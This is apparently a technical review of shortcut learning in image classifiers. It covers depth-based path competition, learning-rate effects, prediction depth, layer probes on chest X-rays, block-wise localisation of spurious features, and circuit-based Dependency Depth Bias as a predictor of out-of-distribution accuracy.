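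Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, each weight changes at the rate:

dw/dt = w^(L−1) (s − total)

The factor w^(L−1) is the product of the other weights on the path. If these are small, changing one weight has little effect on the output, so the weight receives little gradient. Since a = w^L, the strength changes at L w^(L−1) times this rate, which gives:

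da/dt = L a^(2−2/L) (s − total)

Take paths of length 2 and 4, a target of s = 1, and a starting value of 0.3 for every weight. The total strength at the start is 0.0981, which leaves an error of 0.9019. The short path then grows at 2 × 0.09 × 0.9019, or about 0.16, and the long path at 4 × 0.000729 × 0.9019, or about 0.0026. Solving the equations for the rest of training gives these results:

| | Path of length 2 | Path of length 4 |
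|---|---|---|
| Strength at the start | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| Initial growth rate | 0.16 | 0.0026 |
| Time to reach 0.9 if trained alone | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Final strength if trained together | 0.987 | 0.013 |

When trained alone, the long path can learn the task, but it takes about two and a half times as long as the short path. It hardly learns anything when the two are trained together, because both learn from the same error and the short path removes that error first.

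Much of the short path's head start comes from the starting values, because equal weights give the long path a much lower initial strength. If both paths start with a strength of 0.09 instead, the short path grows only 1.7 times as fast as the long one, compared with 62 times in the example. If every weight starts above about 0.84, and the target is high enough to leave room for growth, the long path grows faster.

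The short path's advantage therefore depends on layers weakening the signal at the start of training. Real networks may not meet this condition, because the usual initialisation schemes are designed to keep the signal at a steady scale from layer to layer. The exponential decay that Veit and colleagues measured suggests that the blocks of their ResNet did weaken the gradient, but they measured this decay after training.

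### Competition between paths of equal length

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, studied linear networks that learn several input-output patterns at once. Their simulations used two separate pathways with 1,000 units per layer. When each pathway had two layers of weights, the pathways shared the patterns roughly evenly. With seven layers, each of the strongest patterns was concentrated in one pathway. Networks with ReLU or Tanh units showed the same trend.

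The race equation shows how depth can have this effect. Suppose one path starts with a strength of 0.011 and the other with 0.010. If both have length 2, each grows in proportion to its strength, so the first stays 10% ahead and they finish with 52% and 48% of the target. If both have length 7, the first path's relative lead grows, and they finish with 78% and 22%.

The two pathways in the simulations always had the same depth, and random differences in their starting weights determined which one learned a given pattern. Shi and colleagues therefore showed that competition is sharper between deeper pathways, but they did not show that shorter pathways outcompete deeper ones. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, credit the finding that shallower pathways learn faster to a separate 2022 analysis by Saxe and colleagues.

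A pathway that starts learning first can keep its advantage permanently. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, trained a network with two pathways of four layers each and froze one of them for the first 150 epochs, or passes through the training data. The other pathway learned every pattern, and the frozen one did not catch up after they unfroze it. Freezing it from epoch 750 to epoch 900 had almost no effect, because the network had already learned the patterns.

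In another experiment, Kleinman and colleagues froze one pathway and made the other permanently unable to carry one of the patterns. Once unfrozen, the first pathway learned that pattern and no others. A slow path can therefore still learn something that the fast path cannot represent, as long as the fast path leaves some error to learn from.

### Large steps spread the signal

Gradient flow assumes infinitely small steps, but practical training uses finite ones. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature c, a step of size η (the learning rate) multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, the network overshoots by more each time and cannot settle there.

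Kim and Lee calculated this curvature for parallel linear paths. A path of length L that carries a signal a contributes at least L a^(2−2/L), the same factor that sets how fast it learns. For two paths of length 20 and a target of 1, the minimum curvature is 20 if one path carries the whole signal and 10.7 if they share it equally. A step size above 0.1 therefore rules out the solution in which one path carries the whole signal.

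In simulations with such steps, one path dominated at first, as gradient flow predicts. The error then began to oscillate, and the oscillations moved part of the signal to the other path until the network reached a minimum flat enough for the step size. A small two-pathway network with Tanh units behaved the same way.

Kim and Lee also tested paths of unequal length, which is the case that matters for the depth explanation. With lengths of 3 and 7, the short path again took over first, and large steps then moved some of the signal to the long path. To explain this, they state that the minimum is sharper when the short path carries everything than when the long path does. Their formula does not support this in general. When one path of length L carries the whole target s, the curvature is L s^(2−2/L). At s = 1, the curvature is 3 for the short path and 7 for the long one. The short path is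 sharper only if s is below about 0.11. Kim and Lee base their argument on the exponent, which is smaller for a short path, but they leave out the factor L.

Their main result still holds, because it requires only that some mixture be flatter than the short path alone. For lengths 3 and 7 and s = 1, the flattest mixture puts about 81% of the signal on the short path and 19% on the long path, with a curvature of 2.67. Steps between about 0.67 and 0.75 are too large for the short path alone but small enough for a mixture. In this model, large steps therefore weaken the short path's dominance only within this narrow range, and they do not end it.

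### Learning rates in real classifiers

If large steps also shift real networks towards their longer paths, and if the short paths carry shortcut features, high learning rates should make classifiers less prone to shortcuts. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues report this outcome in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). Each image in Double MNIST, one of their datasets, shows two handwritten digits side by side. The dim digit on the left always matches the label, and the brighter one on the right usually does. They trained five architectures, from a fully connected network to a 101-layer ResNet, on this and two similar datasets. Higher learning rates led to better accuracy on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They did not use rates so high that training broke down.

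The pattern also held for a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained at higher learning rates were less sensitive to the background.

In a short student paper, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) report the opposite. They either added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to each training image, at a position that depended on the class, or changed the brightness of one region. They then compared accuracy on test images with and without these marks. The difference in accuracy was larger at high learning rates, and convolutional networks trained at low rates relied least on the marks alone. The paper is less detailed than that of Barsbey and colleagues, and its abstract and results are inconsistent about which kind of vision transformer is the most susceptible.

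The two studies may conflict because only one included exceptions in its training sets, meaning images in which the shortcut indicates the wrong class. In the training sets of Barsbey and colleagues, exceptions made up 2.5% of the images in Double MNIST and a dataset of coloured digits, and 10% in the other semi-artificial datasets. Suhail and colleagues used patches whose position always matched the class.

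Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism that depends on the training set containing exceptions, which are images where the shortcut gives the wrong class. Early in training, the network relies on the shortcut and misclassifies these images. Large steps make the network's scores grow quickly, so these mistakes become very confident, and the cross-entropy loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose there are two classes, 2.5% of the images are exceptions, and the network classifies by the shortcut alone. If the predicted class scores 1 point higher than the other, the exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss. If it scores 5 points higher, they account for 95%. Most of the gradient then pushes the network away from the shortcut.

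As evidence for their mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues show that networks were more accurate on the test images when exceptions reached a larger share of the loss during training. The mechanism depends on exceptions, and without them fast learning may favour whatever is easiest to learn. An experiment that varied both the learning rate and the share of exceptions could test this. Neither study measured path lengths, and the mechanism Barsbey and colleagues propose does not involve them, so their result does not confirm that large steps shift real classifiers towards longer paths.

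### From speed to a preference for shortcuts

A more basic gap in the linear theory is that it predicts which path will carry a feature, but not which feature the network will use. Multiplying by several matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by a single one, so a linear path of length 2 can compute everything that a path of length 4 can, as long as its layers are wide enough. Either path could therefore carry the background or the bird.

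The theory can predict a preference only with a further assumption, that the short path can compute the shortcut feature but not the core feature. To see its effect, add it to the earlier example. Let the label be +1 or −1. The path of length 2 carries a background feature that matches the label on 95% of the training images, and the path of length 4 carries a bird feature that always matches it. If b is the strength of the background path and c that of the bird path, the equations become:

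db/dt = 2b (0.9 − b − 0.9c)

dc/dt = 4c^1.5 (1 − 0.9b − c)

The 0.9 is the 95% of images where the background matches the label minus the 5% where it doesn't. With every weight starting at 0.3, the background path grows first and its strength approaches 0.9. The bird path then grows at 19% of the speed it would have alone, because the background already accounts for most of the label. It still eventually replaces the background, because only the bird gives the right answer on the remaining 5% of images. If the background matches the label on every training image, the equations reduce to the original race, and the bird path never exceeds 0.013.

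In this model, a short path can delay learning of the core feature, or prevent it almost entirely if the training data contain no exceptions. The background is learned first only because the example places it on the short path, and swapping the two paths would cause the bird to be learned first. The prediction for real classifiers therefore depends on whether they compute backgrounds, textures and watermarks in fewer layers than objects, which only measurements inside trained networks can establish.

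## At which layers do shortcuts appear?

A linear probe measures how readable a class is at each layer, averaged over many images. But a shortcut feature may be present in only some of those images, so researchers looking for shortcuts have often used prediction depth, which assigns a depth to each image. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced this measure in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*.

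### Prediction depth

Prediction depth uses nearest-neighbour probes, which need no training. Each probe compares a new image's activations at one layer of the trained network with those of the training images, finds the 30 most similar training images, and assigns the most common label among them. Baldock and colleagues placed these probes at the input, at the layers or blocks in between, and after the final softmax. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the probe, and every probe after it, gives the same label as the full network.

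Take a hypothetical ten-layer network and a photograph of a waterbird on land, which the network mislabels as a landbird. The probes might give these votes:

| Layer | 0 (input) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds among the 30 neighbours | 14 | 17 | 12 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 27 | 16 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Probe's answer | water | land | water | land | land | land | land | land | land | land | land |

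The prediction depth is 3. Layer 1 does not count because the answer changes again at layer 2. The definition compares the probes with the network's output, not the true label, so it does not matter that "landbird" is wrong. If two of the landbird neighbours at layer 7 had been waterbirds, the vote there would have been 14 to 16 and the prediction depth 8. The figure for a single image is therefore fragile, and researchers usually work with averages or distributions over many images. Searching the training set at every layer is slow, so the analysis tool in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses an approximate search on compressed activations.

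Baldock and colleagues found that networks tended to learn images with a low prediction depth earlier in training. This fits the idea that networks first learn whatever they can compute in a few layers, although the finding concerns whole images, not separate features. Networks also classified these images more accurately, but this was in distribution, where a shortcut can make an image both easy and correctly classified.

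A high prediction depth is not an advantage in itself. Baldock and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish horses from deer with a loss that does not reward confidence and with very small training steps. The probes became accurate only in the last layers, and the network was 69.5% accurate, compared with 87.6% after ordinary training.

### Early peaks as a warning sign

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to look for shortcuts. They proposed that a shortcut feature does harm only if it is easier for the network than the core feature. To test this, they stacked pairs of images from different datasets, much as Shah and colleagues had joined digits to photographs. The top image was the shortcut feature and the bottom image the core feature, and each indicated the class perfectly during training. They then blanked out the top image and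 tested a ResNet-18 on what remained. The figures in brackets are the mean prediction depths of the datasets:

| Top image (shortcut) | Bottom image (core) | Accuracy with the top blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| digits (2.2) | clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5) | 98.3% |
| digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5) | 50.5% |
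| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

With two classes, chance is 50%. In all six pairs, the network relied on the shortcut only when the shortcut had the lower prediction depth, although the last result varied widely between runs.

Murali and colleagues then asked whether prediction depth could reveal a shortcut that nobody had pointed out. They trained one VGG-16 on ten classes of handwritten Japanese characters and another on the same images with a white patch added in a position that depended on the class. The patch reduced the mean prediction depth from 5.25 to 1.06. On images without patches, the first network was about 98% accurate and the second about 8%.

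There were similar signs of shortcuts in chest X-ray classification. In two datasets, one for COVID-19 and one for pneumonia, the diseased and healthy images came mostly from different sources. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, reached its final prediction for many of these images within the first four layers. This was suspicious because people find both diagnoses hard. Grad-CAM, a method for finding the image regions that influence a network's output, highlighted areas outside the lungs.

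A third test concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, so a network can use the drain to identify the disease. Murali and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random diseased patient higher than a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.94 for diseased patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without. The mean prediction depth was 53.43 on a dataset in which every diseased patient had a drain and 75.33 on one in which none did.

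The distribution of depths had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 were present after one epoch and barely changed afterwards, while the one at layer 88 grew as training continued. Grad-CAM linked the early layers to drains and irrelevant marks. In all their experiments, Murali and colleagues could see the suspicious peak within two epochs, when accuracy did not indicate a problem.

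An early peak shows only that many images are easy for the network. An easy core feature would produce an early peak too, so someone still has to judge how hard the task should be. The method would also miss a shortcut that takes many layers to compute.

### Spread-out and local marks in medical images

Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, tried to identify the layers at which a shortcut appears by combining prediction depth with the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They found that different shortcuts appear at different depths. Across several medical datasets, architectures and shortcuts, a shortcut's visual complexity was correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how heavily the network relied on it.

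Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh later attached linear probes to convolutional networks trained on artificially biased images. The shortcut appeared in earlier layers when it was noise spread over the whole image, and in later layers when it was a red square. They proposed distillation at intermediate layers as a remedy. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They froze its image encoder, a ResNet-50, trained 17 linear probes to predict disease from its layers, and recorded each probe's confidence, defined as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5.

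For pneumothorax in the American NIH dataset, confidence stayed low until block 13 of 16 and then diverged between groups. In PadChest, a Spanish dataset, confidence jumped at block 3. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the late change reflects chest drains, which are local, and the early one reflects noise from different scanners, which is spread across the image.

Both interpretations are uncertain. From block 13 on, confidence rose for diseased patients both with and without drains, so block 13 may simply be where the disease becomes readable. Three of the five supposedly drain-free images that the researchers inspected contained a drain. In PadChest, one of the two scanners contributed only four diseased cases to the test set, and its images also carried a letter "R", a local mark.

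The result for drains also conflicts with that of Murali and colleagues, who found drains at layers 4 and 40 of a much deeper network. Training may explain part of the conflict, because Murali and colleagues trained their network on the diagnosis itself, whereas MedCLIP's encoder was frozen. The probes may also contribute. Pedersen and colleagues average a layer's activations over all positions in the image before classifying them. Averaging preserves noise that fills the picture but dilutes a small mark, at least until later layers, where each unit responds to a larger region and the mark affects more positions. The method could therefore make local shortcuts seem to appear deeper in the network than they do.

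### Readable at a layer, used at a layer

All of these methods show where information can be read from the network, but the network's output may not depend on that information, as in the earlier ten-block example.

Baldock and colleagues selected 100 CIFAR-10 images that networks tended to place in the correct class in early layers and in a wrong class in later ones. A nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 of a ResNet-18 classified 98% of these images correctly, while the full network got 25% right.

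Shortcut features can also remain readable without dominating the output. Qiu et al. (2023) observed in *Complexity Matters* that networks retained them even after learning the core features perfectly. Izmailov et al. found in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that ordinary training produces features about as useful as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. A network may therefore represent the core feature well and still classify by the shortcut. Researchers have to change some of the layers and measure the effect to find out which ones matter for accuracy.

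### Training parts of a network on different data

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, do this by changing the data from which each part of a network learns. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Prepare two versions of the same training images. In the clean version, the shortcut feature is unrelated to the label. In the skewed version, it nearly always matches the label.
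2. Train one network on each version and test both on clean images. The difference between their error rates is the damage done by the shortcut.
3. Train hybrid networks, in which the early blocks learn from one version and the later blocks from the other.
4. Compare the hybrids' errors on clean images with those of the two original networks.

Two measures follow for any group of early blocks:

encoding = error(all skewed) − error(early blocks clean, later blocks skewed)

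forgetting = error(early blocks skewed, later blocks clean) − error(all clean)

Spurious feature encoding is the damage that disappears when the early blocks are trained on clean data and the later ones still on skewed data. Core feature forgetting is the damage that remains when the early blocks are trained on skewed data and the later ones on clean data. Each is divided by the total damage to give a share, and a block's contribution is the increase in that share when the block is added to the early group.

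Tsoy and Konstantinov train each hybrid beside a reference network that starts from the same weights. At every step, one network receives a batch of clean images and the other receives the skewed version of the same batch. The researchers then copy the shared blocks from the reference network into the hybrid, while the hybrid's other blocks keep their own updates. All blocks get the same amount of training, and only the skew differs. Swapping blocks between two finished networks would not be a fair test, because a network's blocks adapt to each other during training.

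A ResNet-18 on Waterbirds shows how the measures work. Tsoy and Konstantinov divide it into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5. The two middle rows below are calculated from the shares they report:

| Blocks 0–3 learn from | Blocks 4–5 learn from | Error on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| clean data | clean data | 2.1% |
| clean data | skewed data | about 7.8% |
| skewed data | clean data | about 2.9% |
| skewed data | skewed data | 18.2% |

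The total damage is 16.1 percentage points. Training blocks 0 to 3 on clean data removes 10.4 points, so these blocks account for about 65% of encoding. Training the same blocks on skewed data while the rest of the network trains on clean data adds only 0.8 points, so they account for about 5% of forgetting.

### Where the damage arises

Tsoy and Konstantinov used a different kind of shortcut for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, they watermarked the corner of each picture with a small handwritten digit that indicated the class. On Waterbirds, the shortcut was the background, and on CelebA it was gender, which predicted hair colour. In the main experiments, they applied the skew to 127 of every 128 training images.

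They tested VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, and DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, all pretrained on ImageNet. Block 0 is the first layer, block 5 is the final linear layer, and blocks 1 to 4 divide up everything in between. The shares below are rounded percentages:

| Dataset | Network | Error, clean training | Error, skewed training | Encoding in blocks 0–2 / 3–4 / 5 | Forgetting in blocks 0–2 / 3–4 / 5 |
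|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DeiT-Ti | 3.4% | 17.5% | 81 / 19 / 0 | 4 / 16 / 81 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.3% | 25.3% | 39 / 61 / 0 | 3 / 21 / 76 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 7.2% | 52.4% | 19 / 81 / 0 | 1 / 24 / 76 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% | 11.6% | 30 / 71 / 0 | 1 / 19 / 81 |
| Waterbirds | DeiT-Ti | 2.0% | 19.9% | 51 / 50 / 0 | 3 / 29 / 69 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 18.2% | 37 / 63 / 0 | 2 / 31 / 67 |
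| Waterbirds | VGG-11 | 2.5% | 25.3% | 33 / 67 / 1 | 0 / 33 / 67 |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 10.9% | 25 / 75 / 0 | 2 / 19 / 80 |
| CelebA | DeiT-Ti | 5.8% | 20.4% | 16 / 77 / 7 | 3 / 13 / 85 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 7 / 88 / 6 | 1 / 19 / 80 |
| CelebA | VGG-11 | 6.0% | 21.3% | 13 / 88 / 0 | 2 / 31 / 67 |
| CelebA | ConvNeXt-T | 5.8% | 20.8% | 5 / 78 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 88 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcut learning happens throughout the network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the shortcut and deeper layers mostly forgetting core features. In the table, encoding does occur in earlier layers than forgetting. But blocks 0 to 2 account for more than half of encoding in only two of the twelve cases, both transformers, so "shallow" needs qualifying. On CelebA, block 4 alone accounts for about 60% of encoding in every network.

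The layer at which a network encodes a shortcut depends strongly on the kind of shortcut. All four networks encode gender latest, perhaps because recognising it means combining features from across the face. Dataset and architecture together explain 84% of the variation in where encoding occurs, according to the paper's results section, or 87% according to its introduction. Pretraining also has an effect, which differs by dataset. In networks trained from scratch, the share of blocks 0 to 2 rose to 46% for ResNet-18 and 56% for VGG-11 on Waterbirds, but fell to 18% and 17% on CIFAR-10.

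Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested blocks one at a time. No single block accounted for all of the damage, and the individual shares did not add up to 100%. For DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, they totalled 151% for encoding and 3% for forgetting. A single block from the skewed network did almost no harm, since the blocks around it could compensate by learning from clean data. In one odd case, a VGG-11 on CelebA, adding a single clean block to an otherwise skewed network raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%. The effect of a block therefore depends on what the others have learned.

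### Is there a shallow shortcut beside a deep core computation?

The final linear layer accounts for between 67% and 88% of forgetting, calculated as the damage that remains after subtracting the share from blocks 0 to 4. The core features may still be present at that point. In the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a hybrid with blocks 0 to 4 from the skewed network and only the last layer trained on clean data has an error of about 7.5%, down from 18.2%, which recovers two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The new layer only reweights the same features, so most of the information about the bird was still readable and the skewed network's last layer used it poorly. This is why retraining the last layer can be an effective repair.

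In the opposite hybrid, tested on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, a last layer trained on skewed data did hardly any damage when the blocks before it had been trained on clean data. Training on skewed data therefore probably makes the shortcut feature more prominent in the middle of the network, and the last layer then gives it more weight than a core feature that is weakened but still present. If both features were always available and only the last layer determined which one was used, as in the ten-block example, the last layer should have picked up the shortcut here too.

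This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network has two separate routes, a short one for the shortcut and a long one for the object. Much of the encoding of the shortcut happens in the middle and later blocks, and the early blocks of a network trained on skewed data can support accurate classification if the later ones learn from clean data. The first claim of the depth explanation, that shortcut features need few layers, seems true of some shortcuts, such as a white patch, but doubtful for others, such as gender. The third claim, which links reliance on deep layers to core features, is therefore also uncertain, because a CelebA classifier that relied more on its later layers might rely more on gender.

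However, the measures assign damage to the blocks whose training data caused it, which may not be the blocks that compute the shortcut feature. For example, a watermark might already be readable after block 0, while a clean-trained block 3 prevents it from reaching the output. Block 3 would then receive a large share of encoding, although an earlier block had detected the watermark. The results show that later blocks influence how much harm shortcuts cause, but they do not rule out that earlier blocks detect them.

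### Changing the training of individual layers

If the damage arises in particular blocks, changing how those blocks learn might reduce it. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this on DeiT-Ti, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 with all three datasets. They retrained each network on skewed data, changing either the learning rate or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in one block or two neighbouring blocks. They multiplied or divided the learning rate by three and weight decay by ten. In a separate test, they trained the whole network briefly and then froze all but one block.

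They then checked whether a block's shares of encoding and forgetting predicted how well each change worked. A statistical model that included these shares, along with indicators for the first and last blocks, explained 54% of the variation in success for lower learning rates, 36% for higher ones and 32% for freezing. For weight decay, it explained at most 7%, and the shares had no significant effect.

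The fitted equation predicted modest benefits. Cutting the learning rate to a third in a block with half of the encoding and none of the forgetting would recover about 5% of the lost accuracy, while tripling it would increase the accuracy loss by about 13%. Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts, but they changed the rate for the whole network. Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing layer-wise learning rates and frozen layers separately for each dataset and architecture because the location of the damage varies so much.

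## Do networks that rely more on deep layers do better out of distribution?

The fourth claim of the depth explanation is that networks which rely more on their deep layers are more accurate OOD. Researchers can test this without knowing where in a network shortcuts cause harm. In the most direct test, Peng and colleagues measured reliance on deep layers in up to 144 vision transformers per dataset and compared it with the networks' accuracy on images from new sources.

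### Scoring the connections of a transformer

All the networks used the ViT-B/16 design, which has 12 layers and splits images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In each layer, attention heads move information between patches, then a small fully connected network processes each patch separately. Skip connections carry each component's output directly to all later components. A circuit represents this as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output.

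Earlier work on circuits usually treated an edge as either part of the circuit or not. Peng and colleagues keep all the edges and give each one a weight:

c(e) = average over images x of KL(M without e, M)

Here M is the network's probabilities for image x, and KL is the KL divergence between the probabilities with and without edge e. "Without e" means that the signal on the edge is fixed at its average over the dataset, so the later component receives a signal of normal size that contains no information about x.

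Suppose a network gives a picture a 90% probability of "dog" and 10% of "horse". If removing an edge changes this to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If removing another edge only changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002. Both edges get a score above zero, even though the answer stays "dog".

The calculation needs images but no labels. It also doesn't consider what information an edge carries, so an edge that carries information about the background gets the same weight as one that carries information about the animal if removing either changes the probabilities equally. High weights in the later layers therefore show that a network relies on those layers, but not whether it relies on core features.

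Computing the weights exactly would require running the network again for each of its thousands of edges, so Peng and colleagues estimate them using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method multiplies the change in an edge's signal by the gradient, which indicates how sensitive the output is to that signal. The KL divergence is at its minimum for the intact network, so the gradient there would be zero. The method therefore averages the gradient over five intermediate points.

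To check the estimates, Peng and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring edges, varied their number from none to all, and averaged the difference between the reduced network's behaviour and the full network's. On Waterbirds, this difference was 0.24 for EAP-IG, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen edges and 0.05 for a much slower method. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.33, 0.73 and 0.10. The estimated weights are far better than chance, but they miss much of what the slower method captures.

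### Dependency Depth Bias

Peng and colleagues combined the edges between each pair of layers i and j into a single number, Λᵢⱼ. This turns a circuit into a small table of how much each layer's output matters to each later layer. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted combination of entries that correlates best with OOD performance. The combinations differed between tasks, but connections in the deep layers tended to have positive weights and those in the shallow layers negative ones.

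Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) reduces this pattern to one number:

DDB = log(Σ_deep Λᵢⱼ / Σ_shallow Λᵢⱼ)

The score is positive when the deep connections have the larger total, negative when the shallow ones do, and zero when the totals are equal. A setting τ, which can be at most 0.5, determines how many layers count as shallow or deep. At 0.5, the boundary lies halfway through the network.

The three variants count different connections. DDB_global covers the whole network, DDB_deep concentrates on connections between deep layers, and DDB_out uses only connections that run directly to the output. Their scores are on different scales. On PACS, one of the three datasets, global scores were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, deep scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and output scores between 1 and 5.

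The following example compares two hypothetical networks of six layers. Layers 1 and 2 count as shallow, and layers 5 and 6 as deep:

| Connection | Weight in network A | Weight in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 to output | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Layer 2 to output | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Layer 5 to output | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Layer 6 to output | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Layer 5 to layer 6 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

For network A, the direct connections from deep layers add up to 0.20 and those from shallow layers to 0.40. With natural logarithms, its DDB_out is log(0.20/0.40), or −0.69. For network B it is log(0.80/0.10), or 2.08. The last connection does not affect these scores because it ends at layer 6, but it would count towards DDB_deep. Multiplying all of a network's weights by ten would not change its score, since DDB depends only on proportions.

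If Peng and colleagues also used natural logarithms, an output score of 1 means that the direct connections from deep layers have 2.7 times the total weight of those from shallow layers, and a score of 5 means about 150 times. The phrase "relies on shallow layers" is therefore relative, because most of the low-scoring networks still depended more on the deep layers' direct connections, though by a smaller margin.

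### The networks and the datasets

Peng and colleagues started from six sets of weights. One was random, and another came from a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image without labels. Two came from CLIP, which trains a network to match images with their captions. OpenAI trained one of these, and the other was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images. The last two were trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and one of them was then trained further on the usual 1,000 classes.

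From each starting point, the researchers trained networks with three learning rates, two batch sizes and two strengths of weight decay. For each combination, they trained the whole network in one run and only its last layer in another. This gives 24 networks per starting point and 144 in total. For the dataset that needed the most compute, they used a single weight decay setting, which halves the total to 72.

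The three datasets involve different kinds of shift:

- PACS contains pictures from seven classes, such as dogs, guitars and people, in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A network trains on one style and takes its OOD test on another.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph node tissue, and the task is to detect tumours. The shift is between hospitals, which prepare and scan their slides differently.
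- Terra Incognita contains pictures of animals from automatic cameras at four locations. A network trained at one location sees new backgrounds, lighting and camera angles at the others.

Each pairing of a training domain with a test domain is one task. PACS and Terra Incognita have 12 ordered pairs each, and Camelyon17 adds two test hospitals, for a total of 26. The paper's supplement mentions 34 tasks, but its scatter plots also show 26. The 34 may be an error carried over from a different experiment, which uses 34 Camelyon17 slides as separate test domains.

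### How well does the measure predict OOD accuracy?

Peng and colleagues judge each predictor by R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line can explain, and by two rank correlations. Averaged over these measures and the three datasets, DDB_out scores 0.766 and its best rival, ID accuracy, scores 0.632. The abstract reports the absolute difference between these scores as a 13.4% improvement, but a version of the abstract on the conference website gives 11.0%.

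The table shows the average R² and Spearman rank correlation for each dataset, calculated from the values on the scatter plots. ATC (average thresholded confidence) estimates accuracy from the share of images that the network classifies with high confidence.

| Predictor | PACS: R² / rank | Camelyon17: R² / rank | Terra Incognita: R² / rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.43 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.71 |
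| ATC | 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.61 / 0.82 | 0.20 / 0.36 |
| DDB_global | 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.81 |
| DDB_deep | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.79 |
| DDB_out | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.84 |

All three variants correlate positively with OOD accuracy on every dataset, as expected from the fourth claim. They also do so in each of the 26 tasks. DDB_out has a higher R² than ID accuracy in 23 of those tasks, and DDB_deep does in 19.

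However, DDB_out's advantage over ID accuracy depends on what one wants to predict. On PACS, DDB_out has a clearly higher R², but its rank correlation is only slightly higher (0.90 compared with 0.88), so ID accuracy would rank the networks almost as well. On Terra Incognita, the rank correlation improves more, from 0.71 to 0.84. On Camelyon17, where there are only two tasks, DDB_out ranks the networks barely better than ATC does.

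Results also vary from task to task. When networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches, DDB_deep explained 86.6% of the variation in accuracy and ID accuracy explained 64.8%. When networks trained on art paintings had to classify photographs, DDB_deep explained 89.8% and ID accuracy explained 97.6%, with rank correlations of 0.67 for DDB_deep and 0.85 for ID accuracy. Photographs are an easier test than sketches for most of these networks, because four of the six starting points already included training on large numbers of photographs with labels or captions.

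High scores did not guarantee good performance, especially on Terra Incognita, where even the best starting point led to an average out-of-distribution accuracy of only 34%.

### Pretraining may account for much of the correlation

The six starting points produced networks of very different quality. Peng and colleagues report these average accuracies, here rounded to whole percentages:

| Starting point | PACS: ID / OOD | Camelyon17: ID / OOD | Terra Incognita: ID / OOD |
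|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48 / 20 | 93 / 69 | 57 / 22 |
| MAE | 58 / 24 | 91 / 84 | 63 / 22 |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 92 / 70 | 96 / 88 | 77 / 33 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 91 / 69 | 96 / 89 | 75 / 34 |
| ImageNet-21k | 97 / 68 | 98 / 92 | 81 / 34 |
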